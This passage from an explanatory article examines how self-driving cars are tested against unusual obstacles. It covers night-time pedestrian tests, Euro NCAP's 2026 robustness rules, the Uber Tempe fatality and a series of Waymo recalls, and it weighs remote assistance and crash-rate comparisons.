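Across all four cars, the workwear slightly improved the result, from 12 to 13 of 20 runs. But the Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five runs with the workwear, though it had responded in three of five with standard clothing. A difference that large in this direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Chance seems less likely because the CR-V, from the same manufacturer, had also failed to respond to a reflective jacket in every run. In daylight the Accord avoided the dummy in all ten runs, five with each outfit, so a test done only in daylight would have given it a perfect score.

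In daylight, with the dummy in standard clothing, the Tesla warned the driver in all five runs but never applied its emergency brakes. In three runs it missed the dummy by 14 to 22 centimetres, only because the electric motor slows the car when the driver lifts off the accelerator. In the other two it hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. The same car had braked hard in all ten night runs. A simulation would have reproduced the three near misses only if its engineers had included the motor's braking effect.

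IIHS says manufacturers worked on night-time crossings between 2019 and 2025 in response to its ratings, which now emphasise performance in the dark. Publishing a test in advance can therefore make cars safer, at least in the situation it covers. It also makes a good result weaker evidence about other situations, as in the pesticide paradox.

### Changes to the official tests

Euro NCAP, which runs Europe's consumer car safety ratings, has found the same problem in its own tests. Its protocols are public, and small changes to a scene can greatly affect a car's results. Adriano Palao of Euro NCAP told Auto Express (*Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four pronged shake*) that some manufacturers were "sub-optimising their systems to perform well in our tests" and that others take a more thorough approach.

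In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues describe varying familiar scenes. Some cars that scored well in the basic test did much worse when the team added traffic cones beside the road or parked another car nearby.

Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has tested a wider range of speeds and impact points. The scenario in which the car ahead brakes used to have four test cases and now has eleven speed combinations and seven impact points. Manufacturers predict how their cars will perform, and testers check a random selection of the predictions. Testers may also add a variation, such as a pedestrian who moves faster than usual. For frontal and lane-departure collisions, about 80% of the score comes from the standard range, 10% from more extreme speeds and positions, and 10% from the added variations.

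Clothing belongs to that last 10%, but Euro NCAP does not routinely test it on the track. Manufacturers instead submit their own road data, using the form in Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026). Palao and colleagues acknowledge that the programme is not fully independent in this respect, and they describe the arrangement as temporary. They also acknowledge that a car can perform poorly on variations and still get a moderate to good rating. A car that failed to respond to people in reflective workwear at night could therefore do well in the 2026 tests, especially if its manufacturer had never looked for the problem.

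The permitted track variations are public too. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies them for the test laboratories, and manufacturers can read it. Random selection still discourages narrow preparation, because a manufacturer has to prepare for every variation on the list.

Track measurements by Perez and colleagues suggest which of the new conditions will be hardest. They mounted a production-grade camera and radar on a car and repeated Euro NCAP's tests with other vehicles as targets. The camera detected far fewer targets at night and did worse when they stood at an angle, while the radar was hardly affected. Perez and colleagues also expect clothing and weather to matter a great deal, but they base this on earlier research.

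### Marines under a cardboard box

People who are free to invent their own tests may find failures that a fixed list of tests would miss. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, gives an example in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). The US military research agency DARPA had developed a system to detect people, and its engineers had spent a week training it on marines. In Business Insider's retelling, on the last day eight marines put the device in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to reach it from a distance without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another carried fir branches and pretended to be a tree. The system detected none of the eight. According to Scharre, its developers had trained it to detect people walking.

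Scharre reports this anecdote from a source called "Phil", in a passage quoted in HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*. The published retellings give no sensor settings, detection rates or number of attempts. The distance also varies between them, with WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) giving 300 yards. Scharre's explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it, for example by having the marines walk the same route upright on the same day.

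The story doesn't show how often such a system fails, and it doesn't involve cars. Marines who are trying to hide also differ from pedestrians, who mostly want drivers to see them. But it illustrates how a detector may depend on the posture and movement of the people in its training data. A track programme could cheaply apply this lesson by giving people from outside the development team an unscripted day with the car and whatever props they like. They couldn't estimate a failure rate from such a day, but they might find an object or a way of moving that nobody had put on the test list.

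### Staged recordings and random draws

Track tests can provide data for simulations as well as pass-or-fail results. Waymo, for example, stages unusual events on closed tracks and builds simulations from the sensor recordings. If a team wheels a mesh handcart across a track and records it with the car's own lidar, the simulation can start from the real pattern of laser points, so engineers don't have to guess how much light passes through the mesh. They can then vary the car's speed and the moment when the cart appears, and run thousands of versions without rebuilding the scene.

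The recordings are most useful for conditions close to those in which the team made them. A recording of a cart from the front on a dry afternoon gives little information about the same cart seen from the side in rain. The simulated versions also include only the kinds of object the team staged.

The Mcity safety assessment programme, based at the University of Michigan's test track, draws its cases at random so that developers can't tune a car to a few known speeds and distances. Random cases also let the testers estimate a failure rate, provided nobody has used those cases to fix the car.

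That estimate covers only the collection the testers draw from. If every dummy in it wears a black shirt and blue trousers, the testers will never draw one in a reflective jacket.

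## Unanticipated obstacles on public roads

On public roads, a driverless car can meet things its developer never simulated or staged. Accident investigations and recall reports give the most detailed accounts of these encounters. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). This counts as a recall even if no car returns to a workshop. Waymo owns all its robotaxis and usually carries out a recall by sending them new software.

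### A woman pushing a bicycle

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), she was pushing a bicycle across a dry, street-lit road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour. Its human operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until one second before the crash.

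The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. Within the limits Uber had set on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
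| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. After each change, it therefore treated the woman as stationary. When the class stayed the same for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along her lane, as a vehicle or a cyclist would. Neither prediction had her crossing the road, although a line through her successive positions would have shown that she was.

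The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, only extreme braking or steering could have avoided her. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any such response because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over. After the delay, the car still did not brake hard, because its rules allowed this only if it would prevent the collision altogether. It sounded an alert, planned a gentle slowdown and hit her at 39 miles per hour. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds out would have cut the impact speed to about 17 miles per hour, ignoring the time the brakes need to take effect. Uber's system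 also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the car drove itself.

The crash therefore involved a perception failure (the unstable classification), a prediction failure (the discarded positions) and several policy failures, in which the software followed bad rules that people had chosen. The perception failure alone might have done no harm, because the software could have predicted the crossing without a stable classification if it had kept her earlier positions.

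Uber's earlier crash record gave little warning. Its self-driving test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in the previous 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. The Uber car had hit something in only two. In one, the operator had taken over and swerved into a parked car, and in the other, the car had hit a bent bollard that leaned into its lane.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to take account of an object's earlier positions and to brake even when braking could only reduce the impact. Uber told investigators that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). That result is reassuring, but engineers had designed the changes around this crash, so it is weak evidence about how the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian. Uber seems to have been cautious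 about this too, since it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with a one-mile loop where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour.

### A towed truck, a utility pole and a chain

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

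Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the defect to prediction. The pickup's rearmost wheels were turned, so it did not follow in line behind the tow truck, and the software may have wrongly predicted its path. Waymo had updated all 444 affected cars by 12 January 2024. It described such encounters as exceptionally rare, which is probably true, but the same badly towed pickup led to two crashes because every car ran similar software.

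The next recall followed a collision on 21 May 2024. An empty Waymo car was on its way to a passenger through a Phoenix alley when it pulled over into a wooden utility pole at 8 miles per hour. The Robot Report adds that the poles in the alley stood level with the road, not up on a kerb. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide:

- the pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface;
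- the perception system gave the pole a "low damage score";
- the pole was in the car's intended path;
- there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

A damage score presumably estimates how much harm a collision would do. A car needs such an estimate to drive over a paper bag but not a brick. In *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), Koopman argues that the car correctly identified the pole, but that a wrong setting somewhere marked utility poles as acceptable to hit. He partly acknowledges that this is speculation. His claim that the setting applied to every utility pole also goes beyond Waymo's account, which treats the pole's low score as one of the conditions for a collision and leaves open the possibility that other poles scored higher.

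If Koopman is right, the car did the difficult part of perception correctly and failed because of a single bad value. He suspects that it could drive down the middle of the alley without trouble and that the fault appeared only when it pulled over. If so, a track test with one pole in the pullover area would have found the fault. Waymo changed the software and the map for 672 vehicles, though Koopman regards the map change as a workaround.

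The third recall concerned collisions with gates, chains strung across the road and similar barriers. NHTSA had asked about seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barriers or how it responded to them, but doesn't give the number for each cause. A chain may plausibly be hard to detect because it is thin and blocks little of the view behind it, but a car could also detect a closed gate and still plan a path through it.

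Waymo says it had already identified the problem and was working on it when NHTSA began asking about it, but nearly two years passed between the earliest of these collisions and the November 2024 software release that completed the repair. All 1,212 vehicles in the fleet had the release by 26 December 2024.

### School buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on and off, and other drivers have to wait. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its arm was still out.

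Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault that appeared after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off to clear the road. It did so because of an older feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, which had not caused this problem before.

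The cars detected the bus and responded to it, so perception was not the cause. A wrong prediction then triggered a planning rule that took priority over the duty to wait. Test miles from before August could not have revealed the fault, because the combination that caused it did not yet exist.

On 22 September, Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring. The company knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions. It sent a repair to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

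A different incident had prompted NHTSA's investigation. A Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, crossed in front of it near children getting off, and turned left past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the manoeuvre but gives no cause, so it is unclear whether the faulty prediction was responsible.

### A flood, road cones and an officer's hand

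On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio, during severe weather. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove on. The failure was in how the car responded after detecting the water. A car that enters such water can lose control.

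Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the event, it used weather controls and map changes to stop them from operating at times and places where faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. Waymo described these restrictions as an interim remedy. In its acknowledgement, NHTSA required an amended report describing the final remedy.

Waymo's recall over freeway roadworks covered 3,871 vehicles and at least 13 incidents. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* quotes a passenger who saw signs, lights and distant police before the car sped up.

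Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closures. For the Bay Area, it gives the cause as wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. This could mean a planning failure, such as moving between the cones to get away from slow traffic, a perception failure, such as not registering what the cones meant, or both.

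In November, Waymo issued two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One again concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned a crash in May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the filings, reports that the car correctly recognised the officer's signal and stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. The software had not kept applying the order to stop while the officer was out of sight.

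As in the Tempe crash, the software had useful information and then lost it. In Tempe this happened because a label changed, and here because a truck or car blocked the view. A test that scores each camera frame separately would not reveal either fault.

According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the collision happened on 8 May and Waymo began sending out the update in mid-September. Waymo finished sending it out on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

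### Which kind of obstacle, and which part failed

Most of the cases involve familiar objects in an unusual state or familiar things in an unusual combination. The table also includes a crash involving Cruise, a rival robotaxi company. Quartz reported that in October 2023 one of Cruise's cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet.

| What the car met | Kind | What failed, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|
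| Woman pushing a bicycle (Uber) | Unusual combination | Perception, prediction and policy |
| Bent bollard (Uber) | Unusual state | Not stated |
| Pedestrian dragged after a collision (Cruise) | Unusual state | Not stated by Quartz |
| Pickup towed at an angle | Unusual state | Prediction |
| Utility pole in an alley | Unusual combination | Damage score, map |
| Gates and chains | Possibly a new kind of object | Perception or response |
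| Stopped school bus | Ordinary | Prediction, then planning |
| Flooded road | Unusual state | Planning or policy |
| Freeway roadworks | Unusual combination | Perception, planning or both |
| Officer hidden by traffic | Unusual combination | Keeping track of the signal |

None of these is clearly a new kind of object, like the handcart or the kangaroo. Gates and chains come closest, but they are common enough that any city fleet will encounter them. In five of Waymo's eight recalls (the pickup, the pole, the bus, the water and the officer), the software had detected what it then mishandled. In the other three, faulty recognition may have been a cause.

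Recalls over-represent repeated failures, such as those with buses and cones, because a recall usually follows either several similar incidents or one that attracts attention. If a car fails to detect a handcart once but doesn't hit it, the failure will not appear in the record, and the company itself might not notice. The recalls are therefore not evidence that strange objects are harmless or that perception is nearly solved, but they still show that a developer who tested only whether its cars detect unusual objects would have missed most of the recalled defects.

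### One event, many cars

Several of the incidents came in clusters. Five of the six Phoenix closures happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area, and two cars hit the same pickup within minutes of each other. These clusters look like the common-cause failures that Koopman expects in fleets whose cars all react the same way.

A power cut, such as the one in San Francisco in December 2025, can put out the traffic lights across whole districts, so that every robotaxi there has to work out who goes first at dark junctions. Even if each car does this well, the fleet can get into difficulty because each one may need a little extra time or human help at the same moment. A simulation of one car at one dark junction would not show this problem.

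The 13 freeway incidents are also not independent evidence, because they are clustered and may have come from only two or three road layouts.

### Did the repairs work?

Waymo's school-bus repair is the best test case because the company identified a specific cause and corrected it after what it called "successful validation". In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished updating the cars, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

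The repair may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty software had caused known incidents for only about eight weeks before the repair was complete, while NHTSA's review covered almost a year after it. Suppose there had been 12 incidents in the eight weeks before the repair and 24 in about 40 school weeks afterwards. Two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the repair, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.5 to 0.6. The fleet may also have driven more after the repair. But the later incidents show that wrongly trying to clear the road was not the only problem, or that the update did not fully fix it.

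Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report that a school district in Austin tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. The district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved while a student was crossing the street. The district could have supplied examples that earlier training may have lacked, such as real buses with working lights and arms. But if the cars already recognised buses and misjudged when to move, more pictures of buses would not have addressed the problem. Any fix might also have worked only in the arrangements the district provided.

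Waymo told Reuters in November that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police can only issue citations for violations they see or learn of.

The freeway repair worked less well. In the first version of its roadworks filing, dated 17 June 2026, Waymo promised software that would avoid construction zones and detect when a car was inside one. The company began installing it that month, resumed freeway service on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. On 6 November Waymo restricted where the cars could go, but on 9 November three more entered a coned-off construction area. California then barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway service nationwide.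 According to The Straits Times, none of these entries caused a collision or an injury.

An operator can deal with an edge case by improving the software or by keeping the car away from the situation, and by then Waymo had tried both. Keeping the car away is quick, and Waymo did it within a day of the flood, but it works only if the operator can predict where the situation will occur. Forecasts warn of heavy rain, and road authorities publish many planned closures, but police can close a lane without notice. AutoSpies reports that one Waymo car tried to get around a police rolling roadblock and briefly drove on the shoulder. Withdrawing from freeways altogether avoids that problem, but it means giving up freeway service.

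Neither towed pickups nor poles reappear as a cause of the later recalls. The repairs may have worked, or encounters like these may be so rare that an unrepaired fleet would have gone just as long without another crash.

### Help from a remote assistant

If there are too many edge cases to fix one by one, a car needs another way to handle the rest. Koopman thinks companies already rely on remote assistants, people in an office who help when the car is unsure. He describes today's robotaxi services as a hybrid of computer and human drivers, and argues that the technology is not viable for general use without these assistants, except within very narrow limits. People sometimes notice that a situation is odd before they understand why, and they slow down while they work it out.

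Koopman sets four conditions for a car to rely safely on an assistant. The car must know when to ask for help, the assistant must understand the situation, the assistant must have enough time and control to resolve it, and the company must keep the assistant's mistakes to an acceptable level.

Knowing when to ask for help is the hardest condition to meet, because learned models tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained on. In the recalls, the car at the flood had already detected water that might be too deep, so it could have stopped and asked. Nothing would have prompted a car to ask if it gave a utility pole a low damage score. The same is true of the cars that mistakenly calculated that they were blocking a school bus, unless Waymo had required human approval to pass the bus.

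The assistant may also lack information. Koopman's examples include a pedestrian lying on the ground, who may have tripped or been hit, and a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile back. A live view alone would not show why the pedestrian is on the ground or that the car passed the sign, so the assistant might need to watch the last minute or so of video while the car waits.

A remote operator may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels about 600 metres in 30 seconds, and in the Tempe crash only 5.6 seconds passed between first detection and impact. Remote help therefore cannot replace emergency braking. It suits situations where the car can safely stop and wait, and a freeway lane is a poor place to do that. Waymo's June repair included more remote help for cars already in a construction zone, which might help them leave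 sooner but would not prevent them from entering.

A remote assistant can still make a mistake when all the other conditions hold. If the assistant labels a red light as green, the car has little chance of catching the error, because it requested help after failing to identify the color itself. In its letter about school buses, NHTSA asked Waymo for the criteria by which either the car or a remote assistant could decide to proceed past a stopped bus. The agency evidently considered that people might have been involved in some of those decisions.

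During a power cut, a company may not have enough assistants to help its cars. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 normally needs one minute of help every two hours, which keeps about eight assistants busy on average. If each car needs a minute of help every ten minutes during a power cut, the company needs 100 assistants. With fewer, the queue grows and cars wait in the road. Koopman urges companies to plan for such surges, and for hurricanes and earthquakes.

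He goes further and treats every incident in the news as a failure of one of his four conditions. This is hard to refute, because he can say that any car that made a mistake on its own should have asked for help. It also draws attention away from faults that have a more direct fix. Someone could have corrected the pole's damage score, and a car that asked for help at every pole would be no use as a taxi. His case is strongest for situations that unfold slowly, such as floods, closed roads and dark junctions. He gives no figures for how often assistants prevent or cause crashes, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

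### Crash rates compared with human drivers

A list of failures is weak evidence of how safe the cars are overall. Human drivers also hit poles, drive into floods and pass stopped school buses, but their mistakes don't lead to recalls. Waymo says its cars have driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver and have had 13 times fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes another company figure, 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

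These differences are large, and 170 million miles is enough to measure injuries fairly well. At the US rate of reported injuries that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about 130 over that distance. There are fewer serious-injury crashes, so their ratio is less certain. For example, if the human figure were 39 crashes and Waymo's were three, the 95% confidence interval would run from about a fourfold reduction, still a major improvement, to a sixtyfold one.

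Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to establish how its death rate compares with that of human drivers, whatever the injury figures suggest. At the 2013 US rate, human drivers would have caused about 1.9 deaths over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have a 16% chance of causing none.

The human drivers in the comparison should have driven on similar streets, at similar times and in similar weather, because a fleet that stays off freeways and stops for storms avoids some dangers that people face. People also don't report every minor crash, which may bias the figures in the human drivers' favor. Both ratios come from Waymo, which has an interest in the result. The 170 million miles combine many versions of the software, so the average could hide a new fault like the one in the school-bus update.

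The recalls are consistent with the low injury rates. The school-bus violations and the autumn freeway incidents caused no collisions, and the 16 collisions with gates and chains injured nobody. The evidence supports the view that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the conditions where the cars drive. Koopman reasonably objects to treating these near misses as unimportant, because a larger fleet will have more of them and won't always be lucky. Thirteen cars drove in closed freeway lanes without reported harm, but a road crew could have been working in any of those lanes.

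NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. They have not yet published their findings, so it is too early to group the crash with any of the cases in the table.

### What the public record leaves out

Recall reports were not designed for comparing test methods. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect, but in Waymo's six reports, from the one about the towed pickup to the one about freeway roadworks, that field is blank or marked "NR" ("not reported"). Most of what is known about causes comes from the defect description and the chronology, both of which the company writes.

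Companies also seldom publish whether they had simulated or staged a situation before it went wrong. Koopman asked how a low damage score for utility poles could get through reviews, simulation and road tests. Waymo may never have simulated a pullover beside a pole, it may have simulated one in which the map had a hard edge, or the test may have failed and nobody followed it up. Each explanation would call for a different change to the test programme, and outsiders cannot tell from the recall report which one is right.

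The number of encounters is usually missing as well. Waymo knew of 12 citations in the roughly seven weeks from 25 September to 14 November 2025. That would be one citation per about 9,500 encounters if each of its 3,067 cars met a stopped school bus every weekday, or one per about 1,900 if each met one once a week. There were probably more violations than citations. Waymo says it considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses when it decided on the recall, but the report gives no rate for human drivers or for Waymo's cars.

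In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA required Waymo to state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and to list every related test and simulation, with dates, measures and results. If companies published answers like these with each recall, outsiders could calculate a failure rate and check whether the cars had passed a simulated version of the same encounter.
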